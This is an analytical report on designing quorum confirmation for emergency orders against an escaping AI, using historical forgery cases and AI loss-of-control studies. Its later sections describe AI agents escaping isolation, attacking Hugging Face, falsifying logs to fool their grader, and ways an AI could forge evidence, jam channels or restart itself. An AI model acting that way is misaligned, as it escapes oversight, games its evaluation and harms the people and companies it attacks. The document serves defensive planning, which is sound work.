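Duty rosters can easily speed up signing, but they require the staff described earlier. They are worth setting up only after the orders are ready, since signing 20 minutes faster would have made little difference at Arbitrum.

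Preparation would probably help less with detection than the Binance case suggests. Blockaid needed less than two minutes because every transfer appears on a public ledger, but no such ledger records an AI copying itself between private machines. Even at Binance, the attackers had reached two engineers nine days before they moved any money. The delay after the alarm is easier to remove. Monahan contacted Tether about 12 minutes after the alarm, and a coalition could avoid most of that delay by having its alarms ring the confirmers' devices directly. The AI could then wake all seven confirmers at any time by triggering false alarms, so an alarm should start the checking but never count as approval.

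Deciding is the hardest stage to shorten safely. A coalition can agree beforehand on what evidence justifies each order and whom to call for a second opinion. Arbitrum's council apparently had to work these out as it went along. But the confirmers still have to judge whether the evidence is real, and a forger would most like them to rush that judgement. If ready-made orders and a duty roster save an hour, the confirmers should probably use some of it to examine the evidence.

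## Case reports of forged and mistaken urgent orders

People who decide whether an urgent order is real rarely leave timestamped records like a blockchain's, but investigators and historians have reconstructed a few of these decisions. Like the thefts, these cases show how failures can happen but not how often. Investigators also know how each case ended, so warnings look more obvious to them than they did to people who received them among hundreds of routine messages. A coalition can best use these cases to test its rules. If a rule would have failed against a human forger or a badly run drill, the coalition needs a reason to think it would do better against an AI.

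### Arup: a meeting arranged by the forgers

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, it asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (University of Hong Kong, 2024) reports that the call removed his doubts. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million.

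Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that, according to police, the call had several participants and all of them except the victim were fake. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes a later statement in which Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images".

The employee looked for confirmation in a meeting that the forgers had set up. Three real colleagues who judged the request separately, each with a 10% chance of approving a forgery, would all have approved it one time in a thousand. The faces on the call, like those in the Singapore fraud, came from a single source, so their agreement was not independent confirmation and may have made the request more convincing.

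The payments took a week, so there was time to check the order. The average transfer was about HK$13 million, so a call of a few minutes to the finance chief's usual number after the first one could have saved more than 90% of the money.

In the Ferrari case of July 2024, a caller imitating the chief executive's voice asked an executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book that the real chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Shared knowledge is a weak defence against an AI, but a coalition can still let the recipient choose the test. Confirmers should start any check themselves, using contact details they collected at enrolment, and ignore any link or number that comes with the order.

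### The Netherlands: warnings that looked like mistakes

In March 1942, German military intelligence captured Hubert Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents into occupied countries. The Germans made him keep transmitting to London. SOE had given its operators security checks, small prearranged marks in their messages, so that a missing check would reveal enemy control.

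Lauwers signalled that he had been caught. Malcher, in *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*, writes that London overlooked or ignored the warnings and asked for a place to drop the next agent. TracesOfWar's *England game* reports that the Germans captured dozens of agents on landing between March 1942 and May 1943. The Germans then used the agents' radios to send London messages that seemed to come from separate sources. By Malcher's account, SOE's Dutch section believed for about 18 months that it had 62 underground networks with about 420 members.

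SOE staff in London had an excuse for overlooking the first warnings. The newsletter heroespath explains that messages reached them after two radio hops and at least one round of coding and decoding. Operators who feared detection dropped dots in Morse code and miscopied figures, so SOE taught its officers to forgive small irregularities.

This tolerance failed because officers judged each message separately and so discarded most of the evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the check was missing from 20% of genuine messages and 90% of messages sent under German control. Each missing check then multiplies the odds of capture by 4.5. If one operator in 50 had been captured, the first missing check raises the probability that a given operator was captured from 2% to 8%, which a busy officer could reasonably dismiss. The third raises it to 65% and the fourth to 89%. These figures are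 too high if some free operators forgot the check every time, but even then an officer who kept count would have had good reason to investigate.

Digital signatures remove some of this ambiguity. Computers detect and correct transmission errors, so operators can reject an order whose signature fails. The ambiguity returns if the coalition gives confirmers a duress code, a secret sign that someone is forcing them to approve. Tired people will sometimes enter the code by mistake, and colleagues will be tempted to dismiss a real signal as a mistake. The coalition should decide in advance how to respond to a duress signal. For example, it could rule that the approval does not count until someone has seen the confirmer in person.

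SOE staff eventually tested an operator by ending a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", the usual sign-off between German stations. The operator at once replied "HH". This test took seconds and was more informative than another routine check because the Germans had had no chance to prepare for it. The same test would probably work only once against an AI.

The Germans also used the captured radios to discredit true warnings. Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from a German prison and reached Britain, but the Germans had already radioed London that the pair had changed sides. A Foreign Office minister later told Parliament that the British had detained both men for security reasons from 27 May to 20 June 1944 (Hansard, 1953). A confirmer who comes to a data centre to warn that the AI has taken over everyone's phones could meet the same suspicion, particularly if the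 AI has just used those phones to send a warning about the confirmer.

It is still uncertain why London believed the radios for so long. TracesOfWar describes the affair as one of the war's great mysteries in the Netherlands and mentions the possibility that the Germans were the ones deceived. According to Hansard, no British official witnesses attended the hearings of the Dutch parliamentary inquiry. Forgiving officers and noisy radio links are a plausible but unproven explanation.

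### Berlin, 20 July 1944: who holds the trusted channel

On 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew to Berlin to lead a coup. The plotters planned to use Valkyrie, the army's plan for putting down unrest, and most of the officers who would carry it out knew nothing of the plot. *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944), the opening order, announced that Hitler was dead and that party leaders were trying to seize power, and for that reason placed the country under army control.

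The orders came from a real headquarters over the army's own teleprinters, so they would have passed a check of their origin. But the stated reason was false, because Hitler had survived and the plotters had invented the party leaders' revolt. A coalition would face the same problem if a dishonest confirmer used the proper system to send an order based on an invented escape.

Jander (2019) argues in *Coup by Teleprinter* that the plotters relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". Many officers instead tried to find out what was going on. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the army's forces at home, telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at Hitler's headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive, and refused to take part. The plotters locked him up and kept using his name.

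The best-known check involved Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose guard battalion was sealing off Berlin's government quarter on the plotters' orders. *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (Heinemann, 2020) describes how one of Remer's officers became suspicious and went to the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. Remer followed, still unsure whom to believe, and Goebbels put him through to Hitler by telephone. At about 7 p.m., Hitler gave Remer command of all armed forces troops in Berlin, and Remer promised to crush the coup.

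In Stettin, a regional headquarters on the Baltic, the first order arrived at about 5:45 p.m. The chief of staff telephoned neighbouring headquarters and found that they had done nothing. The check was understandable, but the neighbours knew no more than he did, and each headquarters' hesitation gave the others a reason to wait. Later Keitel called the commander and insisted that only orders from Hitler's headquarters were valid. One of the plotters' generals then called, but when the commander said that he had not yet received the Berlin orders, the general told him to follow Keitel's. The commander hated Hitler and sympathised with the plotters, but he obeyed Keitel.

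These checks correctly showed that Hitler was alive. They also favoured his side because it still had working telephones and the radio. The plotters had meant to isolate Hitler's headquarters, but the partial block on its communications ended at about 3 p.m., before their main orders went out. If the block had held, Remer could not have spoken to Hitler, and officers who wanted confirmation would have had to ask the plotters.

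A coalition could easily find itself in the plotters' position, except that its emergency would be real. If the AI controls the telephone network, an operator who calls the coalition's leader to check an order may hear a perfect imitation of the leader say that there is no emergency. Telling operators to check before acting would then help the AI. Operators need a channel that the AI is unlikely to control, such as signed messages over a separate radio link, and they need to know beforehand that messages on that channel override a familiar voice on the phone.

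Remer's call with Hitler mattered less than it may seem, because staff officers ended the coup at the plotters' headquarters before his battalion arrived. Heinemann points out that the battalion took almost five hours to get there, though the building was about ten minutes' walk from where Remer had spoken to Hitler. At about 9 p.m. the staff officers demanded an explanation from their chief, General Friedrich Olbricht, one of the leading plotters. When he could not give a convincing one, they armed themselves and overpowered the plotters. The radio had been reporting Hitler's survival all evening. Heinemann considers that survival the most important reason the coup failed, so controlling the telephones might only have delayed the failure.

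The plotters started slowly partly because of an earlier false alarm. On 15 July they had sent out preliminary orders before a planned attack, but Stauffenberg did not set off the bomb, and they narrowly managed to pass the orders off as an exercise. They could not risk that again, so on 20 July they waited until the afternoon. A coalition may become similarly reluctant after one embarrassing alert. It would help to have a harmless first step, such as waking the confirmers and staffing the breakers, that needs little approval and no explanation afterwards if the threat turns out to be unreal.

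### Hawaii: one mistaken sender and no way to correct the alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false emergency alert about an incoming ballistic missile because an employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent a live alert during a drill. Oliveira (2018), a retired general who investigated for the state, reconstructed the events almost minute by minute in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*.

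| Time | Event | Minutes after the alert reached phones |
|---|---|---|
| 8:06 | The drill begins and the employee sends a live alert | −1 |
| 8:07 | Phones receive it; staff confirm to a caller that it is false | 0 |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the counties that there is no threat | 2 |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further deliveries but notifies nobody | 6 |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter | 13 |
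| 8:27 | Officials choose a type of message for the official correction | 20 |
| 8:30 | The federal emergency agency, FEMA, agrees with the choice | 23 |
| 8:32 | An official logs in remotely to write the correction | 25 |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio | 38 |

The recording that started the drill began and ended with "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE", but it also contained the words "This is not a drill", as a real warning would. The employee reported hearing only the second phrase. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the federal regulator's finding that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real". The software listed test and live alerts in the same menu and asked the employee to confirm the choice. Such a prompt may catch a misclick, but it is useless against a mistaken belief because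 it asks the same person to make the same judgement again.

A second person would probably have stopped the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that nobody else made the same mistake. Oliveira likewise found that everyone else on the shift had heard the word "exercise". But if the supervisor had left that word out of the recording, the whole room could have believed the missile was real, and any number of people in it might have approved the alert.

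The choice of second person matters too. Oliveira found that the employee had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues did not want to work with them in a two-person team. If a coalition knows that one of its seven confirmers is unreliable, counting that person towards the quorum makes the quorum weaker than it looks.

Staff knew almost immediately that the alert was false, but they had no prepared correction and took 38 minutes to send one. They spent 20 minutes deciding what kind of message to send, five getting advice and logging in, and 13 writing and sending it. Oliveira found that officials wrongly thought they had to consult FEMA. Planners at the agency had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had added one. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times, which made them better at sending a warning but did not teach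 them how to retract it.

Hawaii's agency then began requiring two people to approve both test and live alerts, according to the FCC. It also added a false-alarm message to the system. McGinnis expected the FCC's final report to recommend that more than one authorised person check any alert that affects a large part of the population, and that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the original alert. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a 2019 federal law required FEMA to set minimum requirements for state and local governments that use the alert system.

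The second approval should take Hawaii only seconds, because both people are on duty in the same room. Keeping the delay short matters because, as Oliveira notes, there is pressure to get a missile warning out as quickly as possible. A coalition whose confirmers are asleep in seven cities cannot add an approval as quickly.

A coalition should have its stand-down messages ready for signature in advance but still require a quorum to send them. An "all clear" that was easy to send would have been welcome during Hawaii's false missile alert, but during a real attack a forged one would bring people out of shelter. Confirming a stand-down should take less time than confirming the original order, because the confirmers who approved that order will already be awake.

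### Nuclear command: one decision-maker, two people at the switch

The United States separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from the act of launching them. Only the president can give the order, and no other official has to agree. The president proves their identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes printed on a card. The officers send launch crews a coded message, which the crews compare with codes they keep in a locked safe. Two officers in an underground missile control centre must both accept the message as authentic and turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. A second crew elsewhere must normally do the same before the missiles launch.

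The system therefore has a quorum only at the point of execution, because there is little time for one at the top. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after detection and briefing the president could have ten minutes or less to decide. A 4-of-7 quorum of people who are not on duty would usually be too slow, as it would have been in the Binance theft. The launch crews can act quickly because they are already awake and in place, and because the government distributed the codes long before any crisis.

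The second officer in the bunker checks whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Requiring two keys makes it much harder for a rogue officer to start a war, but it does not protect against a president who is mistaken or deceived. No unauthorised launch is publicly known, which is encouraging but does not show how many attempts, if any, the requirement has prevented.

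False evidence has to be caught before a quorum confirms an order. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and established within minutes that the alarm was false. More people watching the same screens would have seen the same false attack. The check worked because the sensors were separate from the faulty display and the officers could still reach the sensors' operators.

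The earlier formula suggests that an emergency measured in minutes does not require a single decision-maker. If seven people on duty each reply in two minutes on average, four approvals take about a minute and a half. A single designated person with the same average takes two minutes, because nobody else can answer first. The comparison assumes that each confirmer decides alone, so a group that wants to discuss the order will be slower. The experiments on time pressure also suggest that hurried confirmers will make more mistakes. Even so, a coalition that can staff a duty roster does not have to give up its quorum for speed. Sole authority in the United States also has a political purpose with no obvious equivalent in a coalition, which is to keep control of the weapons with an elected civilian.

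A single decision-maker would be an attractive target for an AI, which would need to imitate, deceive or silence only one person. The president has sole authority too, but also has a guarded card, dedicated communication lines and staff who are always nearby. A coalition that gave one person sole authority without these protections would be exposed to the danger.

Missile submarines also reduce the pressure for speed. Because they can survive a first strike while at sea, a president can wait to see whether an attack is real and still be able to respond. A coalition could similarly give itself more time to confirm orders by keeping some way to stop the machines even after the AI's first move, such as hand-operated breakers at every site where the AI might run.

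## Exercises and planning studies for losing control of an AI

Until recently, people planning for an AI that escapes human control could only work with invented scenarios. They still don't know whether they would have seconds or years to respond, whereas nuclear planners know roughly how long a missile takes to arrive. Unlike the thefts and the wartime cases, the exercises and studies on losing control of an AI deal with the right kind of adversary, but the planners decide how it behaves. An attack by AI agents in July 2026 provides some real measurements to compare with their assumptions.

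### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each run had 11 to 14 participants, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts, but 11 of the officials took part in the same run. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

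In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its emergency help in the same week, so acting on a mistaken diagnosis could rule out the response it needs.

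Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was attacking. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the government could carry out a large shutdown, since it would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines. They also wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, but none was available, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors.

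Every group recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. Smith and colleagues report that participants in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable. If experienced officials and analysts can overlook this in a calm two-hour meeting, a coalition should agree on its backup channel long before it needs one.

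The exercise shows what such people would want to know in a crisis, but not how well they would decide. The organisers told the participants in the second turn who was attacking, and the scenario contained no forged order or faked confirmation, so the exercise did not test the coalition's main problem.

### Genuine orders with a false premise

Signatures do not settle some disputes, such as the one over whom to blame. They can show that the confirmers approved an order to isolate a data centre, but not that an AI is running there.

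Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that an AI is behind an attack, and the signatures make it 99% likely that the order is genuine. If the two are independent, the chance that the order is genuine and an AI is behind the attack is 69.3%. Making the signatures 99.99% reliable raises that chance only to 70.0%. Further confirmations reduce the larger uncertainty, about whether an AI is behind the attack, only if the confirmers contribute evidence of their own.

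Without forging an order, an AI could make its attack look Chinese and pit against each other the governments whose cooperation would be most useful. Participants in all four runs suggested investing in faster ways to identify attackers, but an adversary may plant false clues for those methods to find.

If a step is appropriate whoever the attacker is, the confirmers only have to agree that an attack is under way. But the deaths in Los Angeles were real within the game, while a coalition's adversary could invent the whole attack. Even a step like isolating a data centre would then be a mistake. A forger might also hint that a second attack is coming. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made participants favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

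### Who may act, and how soon

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that AI companies' safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, confirmers have to work out during the emergency what would justify a shutdown, as Arbitrum's council apparently did.

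Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast containment measures. If their warning is right, the time before anyone raises the alarm may matter more than the time needed to collect approvals.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. In principle, one actor could carry out any of these alone and on short notice.

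Letting one coalition member act alone saves time but has the same weakness as a president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, which is that nobody else has to confirm the order. The acceptable delay grows in proportion to the harm a forged order would do, so highly destructive measures normally justify more confirmation than cutting the power to one site. Skipping confirmation makes sense only if each minute of delay would do equally extreme damage.

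None of the three measures seems reliable. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer thinks a complete shutdown of the global network would be particularly difficult. Vermeer is also unsure about "digital vermin", programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. Gruetzemacher adds that a program designed to hunt down the AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so releasing it could create a second problem of the same kind.

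Two of the measures would also damage the means of confirming orders. Once the internet is shut down, nobody can use it to call off the shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy the devices that check signatures. Before using either measure, a coalition would have to set up a separate way to send a stand-down order, such as radios in shielded storage.

### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

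Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework covers incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. It divides them into accidents, in which no system intends to escape, and adversarial cases, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do to stop it. In an accident, for example, many AI systems might compete for energy or money so quickly that they drain the supply before anyone can intervene.

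Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic, ready in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices collapse, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. For an adversarial AI, the framework recommends deliberate escalation, in which increasingly senior people authorise increasingly severe steps. Each step stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

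| Severity | Escalation against an adversarial AI | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

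For a coalition, breakers and escalation steps differ mainly in when people give their approval. People approve a breaker's trigger possibly months in advance, and nobody confirms anything when it trips. Each escalation step needs a decision at the time, and the most drastic step needs the most senior people, who may be the hardest to reach.

The division also requires somebody to decide whether an incident is an accident, which is a form of the problem the RAND participants faced. An adversarial AI would benefit from looking like a malfunction, because operators reset a breaker once the fault seems to have passed. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original problem. In one example, the AI leaves behind a small program that checks news and messages for signs that restrictions are ending, then restarts the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests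 bringing machines back in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them. That seems a sensible rule for every reset, including those after apparent accidents.

Gruetzemacher treats detection and verification as outside the study's scope, so the framework begins roughly where a quorum's work would end. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that some incidents may move faster than people can decide, and discusses two ways to act without a fresh decision. The first is a Class 2 breaker with an extreme threshold, for cases where people have already lost much of their ability to respond. Gruetzemacher is wary of using such breakers more widely, because a false alarm could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. The second is a rule that the people who control the infrastructure shut it down if nobody can reach them with other instructions.

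Under such a default, operators treat silence as an order to cut the power. An AI that wanted the power off would only have to jam their communications, which may be much easier than obtaining four signatures. If operators instead do nothing when they hear nothing, an AI that is trying to escape can protect itself by jamming. The coalition has to decide for each site which error would be worse. It could also require some local sign of an attack before operators treat silence as an order, though the AI may be able to fake that as well. Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised breaker should disconnect the machines has a similar weakness, because someone who wants a shutdown can damage the breaker.

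The framework's resilience proposals would help with both speed and forgery. They include backup power and more robust supplies of food and medicine, so that a shutdown does less harm. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers would then be more willing to authorise one. Under the break-even rule, reducing this harm can also make it better to act sooner. In the earlier case with even odds and damage of 100 a minute, the coalition did best to wait for two approvals. If backups cut a forged order's harm from 1,000 to 300, acting at once becomes best, with an expected loss of 150 instead of 384. This holds only while genuine orders are as common as forged ones, which an adversary could easily change.

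### From seconds to years

The fastest scenario in Gruetzemacher's framework is a "cascade event", in which AI systems set each other off as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. It could be over in seconds or minutes, too quickly for people to confirm an order, so the only useful approvals would be those they had already built into a circuit breaker.

Gruetzemacher also describes a short period in which a capable AI has just escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. He doesn't say how long this period would last. If it lasted hours, a quorum could act within it, provided someone noticed the escape early and had an order ready. The RAND exercise allows more time, with a week between the first attack and the discovery that AI agents are responsible.

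Other researchers expect a slower process. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic life and decision-making. In Gruetzemacher's slowest scenario, "slow capture", people come to depend on AI over a period of years and forget how to manage without it.

Seven confirmers would have plenty of time to discuss a gradual loss of control, but they might never agree that it had become an emergency, because each week would look much like the one before. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based on documented behaviour such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown. At level 4, incidents are widespread, a single case may show three or more warning signs, and measurable harm has occurred. At level 5, few options for containment remain.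 A coalition that linked its orders to these levels would have a reason to act at level 4 even if nothing dramatic had happened that day.

These estimates may describe different stages of the same event. An AI could prepare slowly and then move quickly, giving the coalition months of weak evidence followed by a few hours of strong evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That is roughly what happened in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour.

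OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking real companies. Many agents had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to fool the program that would grade them.

The table combines times from METR with later events described by Rodriguez (2026). The dates of the two companies' disclosures come from SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

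| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8, evening | An agent posts the first message on the main shared board |
| 10, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11, about 04:40 | An agent reads files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
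| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI starts pausing its tests after agents attack its own systems |
| 21 | OpenAI publishes its disclosure |
| 25 | OpenAI has stopped all use of the main model |

According to Rodriguez, the agents went from running code in one isolated program environment to having administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports roughly 17,600 recorded actions over five days. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

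Even if seven confirmers took four hours each to reply on average, a quorum of four would approve an order after about three hours under the exponential model, and almost never after more than 13. Noticing and understanding the attack took much longer. Hugging Face locked the agents out two days after one of them first read its files, and OpenAI took several more days to recognise its own models. The agents' activity had fallen sharply before the lockout. METR attributes the fall to the many agents that had stopped running and to the lack of useful findings about the grading program. It does not know why those agents stopped, but thinks an unexpected external process probably killed them.

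Hugging Face did not need to know who the attackers were to lock them out, so the lockout is a real example of a step that can be taken whoever the attacker is. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but it first had to work out that they were its own. A coalition would benefit from preparing both kinds of order, and from issuing the lockout order without waiting for evidence of whose agents they are.

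AI tools can help people understand an attack faster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting an intrusion. The company's analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Confirmers could use similar tools to examine the evidence for an order before signing it.

The records may be false, however. Many agents worked on ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such falsifications. These falsifications were small tests meant to fool an automated grader, not people. But an adversary with the same skill could show confirmers a log that shows nothing wrong, or one that shows a convincing escape that never happened. The investigators also had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents they describe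 as often unreliable, and according to Rodriguez, the model they used had taken part in the attack. Confirmers would need at least some evidence from equipment the suspected AI cannot reach, such as a meter on the building's power supply.

One attack is a weak basis for estimating how fast an escaping AI would move. These agents were working toward a good score rather than lasting freedom, and some ran out of the computing budget for their tasks. An AI trying to stay hidden might move more slowly, while a more capable one might need far less than 13 hours. OpenAI also chose the period METR could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information.

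The attack supports the idea of slow preparation followed by rapid action. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A coalition that woke its confirmers then would have had about two months to examine the evidence, but would probably also have faced a long series of false alarms.

### Agents that signed their messages

The agents faced the same forgery problem as the coalition, because anyone could post on their message board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. A different agent worried that somebody might do this maliciously.

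The agents responded with digital signatures. An agent posted a public key next to its name and signed its later messages. METR believes the main purpose was to authenticate instructions to go ahead, hold or veto. Within about an hour of the admission, another agent reported checking the first signatures. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

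The scheme lacked proper enrolment, because nothing tied a key to an agent except the agent's own claim. At least one agent also considered checking a signature, decided not to, and then reported having acted on signed authority. People at a data centre in the middle of the night could easily do the same, which is a good reason to build the check into the breaker.

Even in this flawed scheme, signatures would make it harder for defenders who discovered such a board to disrupt it by posting false instructions. The adversary might have this protection within an hour, whereas a coalition that enrols its confirmers in person would need days or weeks.

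The agents also used something like a timelock, with mixed results. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, one agent looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. If seven human confirmers took 20 minutes on average to reply, the chance of at least one objecting within 40 seconds would be only about one in five.
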